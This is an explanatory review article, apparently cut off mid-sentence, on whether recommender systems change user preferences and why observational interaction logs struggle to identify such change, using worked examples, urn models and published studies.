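# Identifying recommender-induced preference change from observational interaction logs

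## What would it mean for a recommender to change a preference, and what does a log record?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next, such as the films in the top row of a streaming service or the next song or short video, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Services build these systems from records of what people did before. Researchers and critics have long asked whether using a recommender for long enough also changes what people want. The most readily available evidence is the interaction log, the time-stamped record of what a system showed each user and what the user did. Whether researchers can answer the question from a log depends on what "changing a preference" means and on which facts the service stored.

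Ruth, a hypothetical listener, joins a music service in January. The service recommends music the way real ones do. In her first week she searches for folk singers she already knows, and the home page, which has twenty slots, fills with folk. In the second week one slot holds a jazz piano record, and she plays it to the end. Overnight the service retrains its model on everybody's plays, including hers, and the model's estimate of how much she will like jazz goes up. The following Monday five of the twenty slots are jazz, and she plays three of them. By the end of March half of what she plays is jazz.

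This is a feedback loop, which *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines as a cycle where people's choices determine the data that train the recommender, and its output influences their next choices. The policy is the rule that turns a user's history into the next page, and the slate is the list of items on that page. This cycle is fast on a large service. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform where a typical user is shown about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The system scores several million candidate videos against a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone.

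Ruth's three months of plays fit several explanations. Hearing jazz may have made her like it, or she may have liked it for years and never looked for it on this service. Her new boyfriend may play the saxophone. The service may also have lost its licence for a big folk label in February.

### What a log holds, and what public datasets leave out

A full log of Ruth's visits would have six fields: the exposure, which is the whole slate and not only the track she played; the position of each track on the page; her choice, which may be to play nothing; the time; the access route, which is how she reached a track (a recommendation, a search, her library or a friend's link); and the logging propensity, which is the probability that the policy in use would show her that exposure.

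Without a record of exposure, a week with no jazz could mean that Ruth passed over jazz or that the page had none. The access route lets an analyst pick out organic consumption, the items she found for herself, though a search for a pianist would count as organic even if she first heard the pianist on the home page. Logs also over-represent whatever the system favours, as Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. An analyst can correct for this using the logging propensity, which measures how strongly the system favoured an item.

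Most public datasets that researchers use lack several of these fields. MovieLens, a film-rating site run by the GroupLens laboratory at the University of Minnesota, releases records with four fields: user, item, rating and timestamp (Harper and Konstan, 2015, *The MovieLens datasets*). Netflix released data with the same structure for the Netflix Prize, a prediction contest. The data contain more than 100 million dated ratings from about 480,000 customers. Saito and colleagues' Open Bandit Dataset, from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, is much closer to a full log.

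| Field | MovieLens | Netflix Prize | Open Bandit Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | no | no | yes |
| Position | no | no | yes (three slots) |
| Choice | star rating | star rating | click or no click |
| Time | yes | date only | yes |
| Access route | no | no | recommendations only |
| Logging propensity | no | no | yes |
| Period | 17 years by 2015 | six years | seven days |

The last row is a problem because the two datasets that run long enough for somebody's taste to change have no exposures, and the dataset with exposures covers one week of November 2019. Records of plays and purchases do not fill the gap. Barlacchi and colleagues use Amazon purchase histories and Last.fm listening histories, the only large public records of repeated consumption over long periods that they know of. These list what people bought or played, but not what was on the screen at the time.

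An analyst also cannot assume that the missing exposures were neutral. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) repeats a warning from 1994 that the films people rate on such a site may come mostly from the site's own recommendations. *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* quotes Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, as saying that a new user's first ratings depended on the start-up algorithm in place at the time, which for most of the site's life was a mix of popularity and entropy (roughly, how much raters disagree about a film). Partly for that reason, the team left users with fewer than 20 ratings out of the data, which also removed people who tried the site and did not like it.

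### Preference, behaviour and attitude

A preference is the unobserved disposition that makes a user favour some items over others when both are available. Behaviour is what the user does, such as playing, skipping, clicking, buying or rating. An attitude is a judgement about something outside the service, such as a politician or a vaccine, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. These can easily differ. For example, a person may watch more and more clips of a politician because she strongly dislikes him.

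Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make the gap between preference and behaviour precise. They write a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and describe an item by another list $x$, so that the product $u_t^{T}x$ is the value she gets from the item. In their simulations she then chooses item $x$ from the slate with probability

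$$P(x \mid \text{slate}, u_t) \;\propto\; (\text{share of the slate that is } x)\times e^{\beta\, u_t^{T}x},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that she goes more reliably for what she values most.

Suppose Ruth's exponential term in the formula is 2 for folk and 1 for jazz, so that on an evenly split page she picks folk two times in three. On a page that is 80% folk and 20% jazz, the probability that she picks jazz is 0.2 / (1.6 + 0.2), or 11%. On a page that is 30% folk and 70% jazz, it is 0.7 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 54%. Her jazz listening rises almost fivefold because the mix of songs on the page changed, even though her preferences did not.

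Among real shoppers too, the click rate can vary with the recommendation policy while average tastes stay the same. In Saito and colleagues' experiment, ZOZOTOWN chose at random between two policies each time it displayed recommendations. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other favoured items with a good record of clicks. In the campaign covering all items, the click rate was 0.35% under the uniform policy and 0.50% under the other. Because the policy was chosen at random, shoppers' tastes were on average the same under both.

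Clicks can also rise because the recommender has started serving a taste that users already had. Luo and colleagues report an accidental example. In spring 2022, the short-video platform had twenty-eight celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Late-night use among those users rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase outlasted the campaign by weeks. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the feed had been showing some people too little celebrity material. Because it seldom showed them any, it collected little evidence that they liked it, and so it kept showing them little. On this account, the sleep reminders provided that evidence, and the updated model recommended more celebrity material.

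In one such user's log, celebrity videos take up a growing share of viewing for weeks, just as they would if the user had acquired a taste for them. The randomised comparison is good evidence that the campaign raised use, but weaker evidence that the taste was already there. Luo and colleagues take the underlying preference as given in their model, and weeks of celebrity clips after the campaign may well have made some people fonder of them. However, the boost switched off for a user once a single reminder had appeared in the feed, which favours their reading, because one clip of under thirty seconds is unlikely to change anyone's taste much.

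Real interaction data never include users' true preferences to check estimates against, which is why Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users. To infer $u_t$ from a log, an analyst has to assume some rule, like the one above, that links what people want to what they pick.

### Changed compared with what?

To claim that a recommender changed Ruth's taste is to compare her with a Ruth who does not exist, one who spent the same three months with something else in its place. Write $u_t^{\pi}$ for the preferences a user would have at time $t$ if policy $\pi$ had picked her slates from the start, and $u_t^{\pi_0}$ for those the same user would have had under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Recommender-induced preference change is the expected difference

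$$\Delta_t(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t^{\pi}-u_t^{\pi_0}\right].$$

The average is taken over users, so it can be zero even when half of them have moved one way and half the other. Organic drift is the change that would also have occurred under the baseline, $u_t^{\pi_0}-u_0$, where $u_0$ denotes initial preferences. Organic drift and the induced change sum to the total change from $u_0$.

For any one user, at most one of $u_t^{\pi}$ and $u_t^{\pi_0}$ ever occurs. Comparing people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them does not recover the other one, because of self-selection. Users' tastes, and the directions in which those tastes are already changing, affect whether they use, follow, ignore or leave a recommender. Within one person's history, the problem is confounding by anything that affects both what the system shows her and what she later chooses. The saxophonist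 is a confounder because he leads Ruth to search for John Coltrane, her searches bring more jazz to her home page, and she would have played more jazz even without a home page.

Many discussions leave the choice of $\pi_0$ unstated. In a made-up but plausible example, listeners' average liking for jazz, on a scale from 0 to 100, starts at 40 and is 46 after three months with the current recommender.

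| Baseline | Liking for jazz after three months | Induced change |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences frozen at the start | 40 | +6 |
| Random recommender | 43 | +3 |
| Previous version of the recommender | 46 | 0 |
| No recommender (search and library only) | 50 | −4 |

For the same recommender and listeners, the four comparisons give answers that differ even in sign. Compared with the frozen baseline, the recommender moved listeners towards jazz. Compared with a service that has only search and a library, it reduced their shift towards jazz, because they gained six points instead of the ten they would have gained on their own.

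The easiest baseline is to assume that preferences would otherwise have stayed fixed, since this needs only a before and an after measurement. It is also the worst, because it attributes all organic drift to the recommender. Carroll and colleagues, who try it, call it very crude. They also use a random recommender to approximate having none, but a page of random tracks is unusual in itself and may put people off styles they would have enjoyed among better-chosen tracks. "No recommender" is probably what most people have in mind when they worry about these systems, but a catalogue of millions of tracks has to appear on the screen in some order, and it is hard to say what would be left of an endless video feed without one. A company's own experiments usually use the previous version of the recommender as the baseline. Luo and colleagues' control group, for instance, kept the platform's standard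 policy. That comparison can show whether an update made a difference, but not the effect of anything the old and new versions have in common.

The sign also changes in simulation work. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and listening, varying the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list instead of choosing alone. On the Last.fm data, users who relied more on recommendations ended up spreading their listening more evenly than users who never used them, but everyone's listening became less even over time, at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is illusory. However, the recommender's causal effect is the difference from users who took no recommendations, and in these results that difference is a gain in evenness. The narrowing that also happens without recommendations is drift. Part of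 that drift may come from how they modeled independent choice, since 40% of the items a simulated user considers alone are ones she has often chosen before.

### Splitting an observed shift

Analysts mostly start from a line on a chart, such as average jazz listening by month, and that line mixes five things:

observed shift = induced change + organic drift + change in who is in the sample + change in what is on offer + change in measurement

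The five terms are an accounting device. They can interact, so their sizes depend somewhat on the order in which one removes them, and very different values can produce the same log.

Changes in the makeup of a sample can have a large effect on the measured trend. Spinelli and Crovella (2018), in *Unravelling the Dynamics of Online Ratings*, followed film ratings on Amazon, Rotten Tomatoes and Twitter from each film's first review to its 200th. Across all films, ratings seemed to rise on all three sites. But few films reach 200, and better-liked films get more reviews, so the later ratings came increasingly from better-liked films. Among films with at least 200 reviews, ratings rose on Rotten Tomatoes, fell on Twitter, and fell and then rose on Amazon.

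Spinelli and Crovella then fitted a model that splits each rating into an overall mean, a film effect, a user effect, and an effect for how well the user and film match, and allows for change over time. Users' own average ratings hardly moved, but the mix of users leaving ratings changed, which accounted for about half of the overall change on Amazon by the 200th review. The match effect shifted noticeably only on Amazon, and they interpret this as the effect of recommendations. It might equally come from shoppers who read the earlier reviews and chose better.

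The selection listeners see changes when a label leaves or a new series arrives, and also when the recommender rearranges the page. Rearranging the page affects what listeners play, which may matter a good deal to folk singers. This counts as induced preference change only if listeners would now choose differently when shown the *old* page.

Koren (2010), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, gives everyday examples of organic drift, such as people switching their favourite genre, changing their view of an actor, or shopping differently after a change in the family. His Netflix data also contain the clearest example of a change in measurement. In early 2004 the mean rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6, which Koren describes as an abrupt shift of the rating scale. Customers across the service are unlikely to have all started enjoying films more at the same moment.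 Koren adds that a user's "3 stars" can go from meaning indifference to meaning disappointment, and that several members of a household may share one account, so an apparent change of taste may be a change of viewer.

The recommender can also distort the ratings used to measure preference. In laboratory experiments reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that displayed recommendations bias the ratings people give after consuming an item. Showing the recommendation as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, but no design removed it. Changes to a site do not always shift its ratings noticeably, however. MovieLens moved to half-star ratings in 2003 and later replaced its rating widget, yet GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets* describes the distribution of ratings over 17 years as surprisingly consistent. A steady average is some evidence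 that the scale was stable, but it could also result from changes in the scale and in the users that cancelled out.

### A narrower diet

Much of the worry about recommenders concerns diversity, which can mean two things. Within-user diversity is how spread out one user's choices are, and across-user diversity is how much users differ from one another.

Barlacchi and colleagues measure the spread within a user by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If Ruth plays five artists twice each, her Gini is 0. If she plays one artist six times and four others once each, it is 0.4, and it approaches 1 when one artist out of many accounts for nearly all her plays. The calculation covers only the artists she played, so it measures evenness but not range, and a listener who plays two artists five times each also scores 0. They measure differences between users by the overlap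 between two people's histories. If Ruth and a neighbour have played ten artists between them and three are common to both, their similarity is 0.3.

Diversity within each person's consumption can rise while diversity between people falls. If a service moves every listener from three favourite bands to the same thirty hits, each listener hears a wider range of music, but the listeners become more alike. In the Amazon simulations, similarity between users more than doubled under three of the recommenders as reliance on recommendations rose from zero to complete.

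Suppose Ruth's log shows a narrower range of music in June than in January. Her page may have narrowed, in which case the formula above predicts that her plays would narrow even if her taste stayed the same. She may have sampled ten styles in January because she was looking for something, and stopped when the service found it. Her daughter may have stopped sharing her account and got her own. A preference concerns what someone picks when alternatives are available, so it would be more informative to compare Ruth's choices from the same page in both months. If she passes over folk in June that she played in January, her taste has probably changed, though the saxophonist could still be the cause. Taste can also change without any change in the log, because a listener whose page only ever offers folk may keep playing it after she stops liking it.

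## Why can one log fit both users who changed and users who did not?

Even a log that records every exposure and every choice can fit both users whose tastes changed and users whose tastes did not. A hypothetical service with two genres, A and B, is enough to show this. Every day it offers each user one item from each genre, and the user plays exactly one of them.

In the urn world, all users start alike, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Each user has an urn (known as a Pólya urn) that starts with one A ball and one B ball. Each day she draws a ball, plays that genre, then returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. Her chance of playing A is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 after one day of A, and 10/11 after nine straight days of A.

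In the fixed-taste world, each user has a permanent chance of playing A, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users. A user with a chance of 0.9 plays A on about nine days in ten, from her first week to her last.

| Days 1 and 2 | Urn world | Fixed-taste world |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | average of $p^2$ = 1/3 |
| A, B | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | average of $p(1-p)$ = 1/6 |
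| B, A | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | average of $(1-p)p$ = 1/6 |
| B, B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | average of $(1-p)^2$ = 1/3 |

Longer logs agree too. For any sequence of $n$ days with $k$ plays of A, in any order,

$$\underbrace{\frac{(1\cdot 2\cdots k)\,\times\,(1\cdot 2\cdots (n-k))}{2\cdot 3\cdots (n+1)}}_{\text{urn world}}=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\underbrace{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}_{\text{fixed-taste world}}$$

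For example, the sequence A, A, B, A has probability 1/20 in both the urn world and the fixed-taste world. Every other possible log also has the same probability in both, so a million more users or ten more years of data would not help tell them apart. Yet what users happened to play causes all of the differences in their tastes in the urn world and none of them in the fixed-taste world.

Suppose the service now puts a banner on day 2 over whichever genre the user chose on day 1, and that banners have no effect on anyone. Two thirds of users who see a banner for A play A on day 2, compared with one third of users who see a banner for B. An analyst who compares the two groups will think that the banner doubles the audience for A. In the fixed-taste world, she has mistaken self-selection for an effect, because the people who see the A banner are mostly people who like A. In the urn world, playing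 A on day 1 raised their chance of playing it again, and that same play determined which banner they saw. She can't fix the comparison by restricting it to users who made the same choice on day 1, because they all saw the same banner.

An experiment can easily distinguish the two worlds. On day 1 the service picks some users at random and offers them only A, and on day 2 it offers them both genres again. On day 2 these users play A with probability 2/3 in the urn world, but with probability 1/2 in the fixed-taste world, because they are a random sample of users and the day of A did not change their tastes. With 200 users in the experiment, the gap between the two probabilities is nearly five standard errors.

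This assumes that an imposed play reinforces a taste as much as a chosen one. If people only grow to like music they chose themselves, the result would be 1/2 in both worlds. The result also depends on when the play is imposed. After 100 days each urn holds 102 balls, and one imposed play of A raises the average chance of A from 50% to about 50.5%. So an experiment on long-standing users could find almost nothing even if their first few weeks on the service had formed their tastes.

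### State dependence and heterogeneity

Statisticians first met this problem in accident records. Workers who have had one accident are more likely to have another, either because the first accident changed them or because some workers were always more prone to accidents. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, takes up the same question for employment. He calls state dependence true when an experience alters the preferences, prices or constraints that affect a person's later choices, and spurious when past experience predicts later choices only because it reflects lasting differences between people (heterogeneity).

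Heckman also uses urns to explain the possibilities. He describes the reinforcing urn, urns that differ from the start, and an urn that represents organic drift, whose contents change at random after each draw, whatever the person drew. He notes that the reinforcing urn and the fixed urns are indistinguishable exactly when a draw of either colour adds the same number of balls and the fixed tastes follow a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that includes the even spread above.

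Unequal reinforcement makes one order of plays more likely than the other. If only genre A is habit-forming, so that playing A adds a ball and playing B adds nothing, then the sequence A, B still has probability 1/6 but B, A has 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With fixed tastes, the two orders are equally likely however the tastes vary between users, because $p(1-p)$ equals $(1-p)p$. An analyst can therefore count the orders and reject fixed tastes if the counts differ.

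Heckman's data include 332 married women aged 30 to 44, of whom 49 worked in exactly two of the three years from 1968 to 1970. If each woman's chance of working were the same every year, the three possible orders would be equally common, at about 16 women each. But 24 women worked in the first two years, 20 in the last two, and only 5 in the first and third. Neither the urn world nor the fixed-taste world predicts that the working years would usually be consecutive, because in both, the probability of a sequence depends only on the number of years worked, not on their order.

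Runs like these might occur because having a job one year makes a woman more likely to have one the next. They might also come from circumstances missing from the data that last a year or two, such as a parent's illness. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) points out that finding that order matters is not enough to tell whether past choices changed people, outside influences persisted, or people's types shifted for other reasons.

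Both extreme accounts can fit any log if nothing restricts them. An analyst can describe the users as identical at the start, with choice probabilities that depend on their past in whatever way reproduces the log. The analyst can also describe them as people who were always going to make exactly those choices in that order, unaffected by anything they played. To prefer one account to the other, the analyst has to assume something about how tastes drift or how reinforcement works.

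Heckman assumed that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution and allowed them to persist from year to year. Under these assumptions, he found some true state dependence among women aged 45 to 59 and only weak signs of it among the younger women. Methods that handled heterogeneity poorly overstated the effect of past employment by a large amount. He also found that the unmeasured influences faded over time, contrary to the common assumption that each person has a permanent component plus random noise.

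Later work has replaced some of these assumptions with weaker ones. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) makes no assumption about how lasting differences between people are distributed. Within a logistic choice model, economists can recover the cost of switching away from one's last choice under mild conditions. To recover the effect of having stayed with a choice for a long time, they must also assume that extra experience stops mattering after some finite number of periods. However, the method still requires the differences between people to stay fixed over time, which for music listeners means assuming away most organic drift.

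True state dependence would not show that a preference had changed, either. Heckman tentatively attributed about half of the effect of past work to higher wages, which increase what a woman gains from working but need not change what she wants. The other half included psychological reinforcement, but also factors such as the fixed cost of entering work. Exploring a new genre on a music service takes some initial effort too. Once Ruth has played one jazz album, she knows where to find others and which pianists to search for, and she may play more jazz for that reason alone.

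### Influence or resemblance

Sociologists face the same difficulty when they study friends. If Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows, Joey may have inspired him. Or both may have jumped because they like thrills, a taste that also led them to become friends through a love of roller-coasters. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses this example to introduce a proof that observational data cannot in general separate influence between friends (contagion) from the tendency of similar people to become friends (homophily).

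The proof needs an unobserved trait, here the taste for thrills, that affects both who becomes friends with whom and what people do later. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about his trait, and the friendship is evidence that Ian's trait is similar. Ian's trait affects what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey does not influence him. Controlling for Ian's own past does not remove this association. Adding a third friend, letting the trait change over time, or assuming that all the relationships are linear does not remove it either.

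Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular workaround. Some researchers had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, then real influence should make Joey's behaviour a better predictor of Ian's than the reverse. This difference still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 simulated networks, each with 400 people and no influence. It arose because the simulated people preferred to name friends near the middle of the hidden trait's range, and the trait's relation to behaviour was nonlinear.

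In a recommender, an item takes the place of the friend. The service builds Ruth's page to match her tastes, and those tastes also affect what she plays next month. The page therefore predicts next month's plays even if it has no effect on her.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas assigned everyone one of two initial choices by coin flip, then let people copy their neighbours. People who shared a visible trait were more likely to be neighbours, but the trait had no direct effect on their choices. After 3,000 updates, one choice had nonetheless become associated with one value of the trait. Similarly, if a service shows people what similar listeners play, copying within age groups could by itself lead older listeners to prefer jazz and younger ones folk, and an analyst might attribute the difference to natural tastes at different ages.

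An analyst can restore identification by observing either the part of the trait that affects later behaviour or everything about the trait that affects who becomes friends. A platform looks well placed for the second, because the software that chooses the page can use only information the platform holds. The saxophonist who got Ruth interested in jazz affects her page only through her searches and plays, so an analyst who adjusts for them controls for him as a confounder of what the page shows.

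### Confounding on a platform that records everything

In practice, platforms often discard this advantage. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo show how ordinary engineering does this in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025). They argue that a model of clicks can safely leave out a piece of information, or feature, that the live system did not use to choose recommendations, even if the feature strongly affects clicking. But leaving out a feature the system did use creates the same bias as never having recorded it.

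In a hypothetical music service, half the users have jazz in their library and half do not. The live system uses this to show each user the more suitable of two tracks nine times in ten.

| Click rate | Jazz track | Folk track |
|---|---|---|
| Users with jazz in their library | 20% | 14% |
| Users without | 2% | 10% |
| All users, if each track went to everyone | 11% | 12% |
| What the log shows when the analyst ignores the library | 18.2% | 10.4% |

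The jazz track does well in the log because the system mostly showed it to people who like jazz. A team that dropped the library feature and trained on this log would recommend jazz to everyone and get an 11% click rate, when folk would have got 12%.

Merkov and colleagues describe a team that starts with random recommendations, builds a model on one feature, and then adds a second. Both steps are sound. The team later decides that the second feature is not worth its engineering cost and goes back to the one-feature model, training it on the previous day's log. That log comes from a system that used both features, so the one-feature model learns the wrong click rates. In simulations, the click rate fell on the day the team deployed this model and recovered the next day, when the training log again came from a system with one feature.

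Waiting a day does not help during an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its system. Many companies train both versions on the combined log. If version B uses the second feature and version A does not, B's recommendations confound A's model for as long as the test runs. Even with random assignment, the test therefore underestimates how well A would perform if it were trained only on its own log. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

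Dividing the work between teams has a similar effect. One team may predict clicks while another predicts which clicks lead to a sale, and the system multiplies the two predictions to choose an advertisement. Each team picks its own features, so each leaves out some that affected what people saw through the other team's model. Merkov and colleagues recommend first fitting one model with all the features, then simplifying the policy if engineering requires it.

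Their evidence on size is limited because they simulated the click rates and did not measure losses in Criteo's own systems. They also studied clicks rather than changing tastes. Still, a researcher studying taste from a platform's log needs every feature the live system used on each date, and researchers outside the company seldom have them. Even complete features account only for what the system showed on a given visit. They do not account for how often Ruth opens the app, which is up to her and which the saxophonist can affect directly.

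### When exposure and preference affect each other

A lasting change of taste takes more than one page, and in a feedback loop each page may alter the tastes that shape the next one. The urn world shows why this is a problem. On day 1 the service offers each user only one genre, picked at random, and on day 2 users choose freely. On day 3 the service again offers only one genre, which nine times in ten is the one the user chose on day 2, and on day 4 users choose freely again. The table gives the effect of an A page, compared with a B page, on the chance of playing A on day 4.

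| | Page on day 1 | Page on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 32 points | 20 points |
| Estimate from comparing all users | 32 points | 41 points |
| Estimate from comparing users with the same choice on day 2 | 20 points | 20 points |

The choice on day 2 confounds the effect of the page on day 3, so the analyst has to hold that choice constant when estimating this effect. But the page on day 1 has its effect partly through the same choice, and holding it constant removes that part. With two pages, she can use a different comparison for each. To estimate the effect of a whole sequence of pages, she has to get both effects right at once. Weighting methods from epidemiology can do this if the log contains everything that drives exposure.

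The trouble is worse when users also differ in ways the log does not show. Shin (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, studies a model in which person $i$ chooses an option at time $t$ whenever

$$\rho\,Y_{i,t-1}+\beta X_{it}+\alpha_i \ge u_{it}.$$

Here $Y_{i,t-1}$ is her previous choice, $X_{it}$ is a circumstance that her past choices may have shaped, $\alpha_i$ is her lasting taste, and $u_{it}$ is chance. In a recommender, $X_{it}$ would be the exposure, $\beta$ its immediate effect, and $\rho$ the effect of the last choice on the next. Shin lets the next exposure depend on the last exposure and the last choice, by a rule that can vary between people and is unknown to the economist. The usual method for such models cancels out $\alpha_i$. With this feedback, it fails however long the data run, and Shin shows that the failure is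 not limited to that method. Economists must restrict either the feedback rule or the way each history begins. A platform that stores its logging propensities knows its own feedback rule, so its task is probably easier than that of Shin's economist.

### Policies without overlap

Shin also assumes overlap, meaning that every exposure has a nonzero chance of occurring, whatever came before it. The two-genre service violated this condition by showing a banner for A to everyone who chose A, so the log contains nobody who chose A and saw a banner for B. Adjustment cannot supply this missing group, so an analyst can only extrapolate from other users.

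A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring item has the same defect. The policy in Merkov and colleagues' simulations avoids it by showing the top item with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise choosing uniformly at random from all the items. With ten items and $\epsilon$ at 5%, each of the others gets half a percent of displays, which is enough to estimate a click rate from a large log. With a million items, the random choice would show each one on average once in 20 million displays.

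Measuring changes of taste requires overlap across whole histories. To learn from a log what a month of B does to a user the system classifies as a fan of A, an analyst needs similar users who got a month of B. If the service had two genres and the same 5% of randomness, such a user would see B with probability 2.5% each day, and the probability of seeing it thirty days in a row would be about $10^{-48}$. A company can learn a good deal about the next click from this randomness, but much less about long-run preferences.

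### Reading preferences from choices

In the two-genre service, a user's preference is simply her chance of playing A when both genres are in front of her. Real logs need a model to get from choices to preferences. *Dually Enhanced Propensity Score Estimation in Sequential Recommendation* (2023) uses a simple one, in which a click happens only if the item suits the user and she is aware of it:

$$\text{click} = \text{relevance}\times\text{exposure}.$$

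If an item's click rate rises from 10% to 20%, the item may have become twice as likely to suit people, or people may have become twice as likely to notice it. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) tries to correct for this by estimating the probability that each item was exposed at each time. The correction depends on an accurate record of exposure. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited a news recommender and found that the logs missed some of the places where articles could appear, and that listing an article as a recommendation did not establish that it had reached the reader's screen.

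More detailed choice models are also ambiguous. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, a user's choices depend on her preferences $u_t$ and her reliability $\beta$ only through their product. If Ruth's listening becomes more concentrated on jazz while the page stays the same, she may like jazz more, or she may just be less inclined to experiment. To attribute the change to $u_t$, the analyst has to assume that $\beta$ stayed the same.

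She also needs a rule for how preferences change over time. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either borrow such rules from existing models of opinion and psychology or learn them from data. Learning the rule from a log does not avoid the problem of the two worlds, because a flexible enough model could learn either the urn or the fixed tastes and predict the next choice equally well. Good predictions on held-out data are therefore weak evidence that a model correctly describes how people change.

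### Users who leave

Finally, people who stop using a service often do so for reasons connected with their tastes. Suppose that in the fixed-taste world, half of the users who play B on day 1 are disappointed with the selection and never come back. The share of users who play A rises from 50% on day 1 to 56% of the remaining users on day 2. A chart of the service's total listening therefore shows a shift towards A, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

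A careful analyst might follow only the users present on both days. Among them, 67% played A on day 1 and 56% on day 2, so the same log now shows a shift *away* from A. Keeping only the users who stayed selects for people who happened to play A on day 1, including some who do not usually like it. Neither chart shows that every user's tastes stayed the same.

Researchers routinely apply filters like this. Heckman kept only women who stayed married to the same man through seven years of data, and MovieLens includes only users with at least 20 ratings. If leaving depends only on things in the log, an analyst can correct for it by giving more weight to users who stayed but resemble those who left. This correction fails if the recommender itself drove users away, for example by filling the page with jazz until folk listeners lost interest in music, because the users whose tastes changed most would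 then have no later choices in the log.

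## What have studies of logged behaviour found about narrowing tastes?

Much of the research that uses logs to study taste looks for the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's term for the way personalised services might isolate people from a variety of views and content. In a log, a filter bubble would appear as a user's choices growing more alike because of what the recommender shows her. Published findings conflict. The choices of film fans who took recommendations narrowed less than the choices of those who ignored them, but on Spotify, the music people got from recommendations was less varied than the music they picked themselves.

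### Film ratings on MovieLens

In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and four colleagues reported what they believed was the first measurement of the effect on individual users. They took rating histories from MovieLens and compared films by the tags users had given them, treating two films as similar if the same tags suited both.

According to Nguyen's (2014) post on the GroupLens website, the team dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens picks the films that newcomers rate. They also dropped the next three months of ratings, when newcomers may be rating films they saw before joining and the system is still learning their tastes. They split each user's remaining ratings into blocks of ten consecutive ratings. They classed users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks as followers, and those who never took any as ignorers. They then compared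 each group's first blocks with its last.

Both groups' choices narrowed, but the followers' narrowed less. The followers also rated films more highly. MovieLens's recommendation lists narrowed too, though *Exploring the filter bubble* describes this narrowing as slight. Nguyen concludes that people's choices narrow naturally as their preferences develop, and that a recommender can slow this.

This design uses the ignorers to estimate how much the followers would have narrowed without recommendations. It assumes that the followers would have narrowed as much as the ignorers did. That is doubtful, because the team sorted people by what they did over the whole period in which the narrowing took place. Someone who stays curious may keep finding films she wants on the recommended lists and so count as a follower, while someone who has settled on samurai films can find them without help and so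 count as an ignorer. In the made-up example below, recommendations have no effect on anyone. Half of the 100 users keep their range, and the other half lose ten points of it for other reasons.

| | Users who keep their range | Users who lose ten points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |
| In between | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorers | 10 | 30 | 7.5 |

The followers appear to narrow only a third as much as the ignorers, which is the MovieLens result in an exaggerated form.

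Whether a user counts as an ignorer also depends on how long they stay. If every user has a 10% chance of taking a recommendation in any given block, 73% of users with three blocks will never take one, compared with 4% of users with thirty blocks. Ignorers would then tend to have short histories, with less time between their first and last blocks. This should make their narrowing look smaller, so it probably reduced the difference that Nguyen found.

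Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, object that the comparison leaves out everyone who sometimes took recommendations. Without these users, it can't show whether narrowing slows steadily as people take more recommendations or only among an unusual group at one end, and it can't give an average effect for all users. If the recommender shapes people's tastes mainly when they are new, dropping the first few months also misses that change, because it comes before the first block.

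### Narrowing without a recommender

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers a model to explain why even people who never take recommendations narrow. Each user has a fixed true value for every item but learns it only by trying the item. The items sit on a ring, and neighbouring items tend to have similar values, so she learns something about nearby items by trying one. She always picks the untried item that looks best given what she knows.

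Their example has four items, numbered 0 to 3 around a ring. At first the user expects a value of 0 from each. She tries item 0 and gets 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, she now expects 0.25 from items 1 and 3, but only 0.125 from item 2 on the far side. She therefore tries a neighbour next, and if she likes that too, she has more reason to stay in the same part of the ring.

Users who dislike risk narrow more. The model values an uncertain item at

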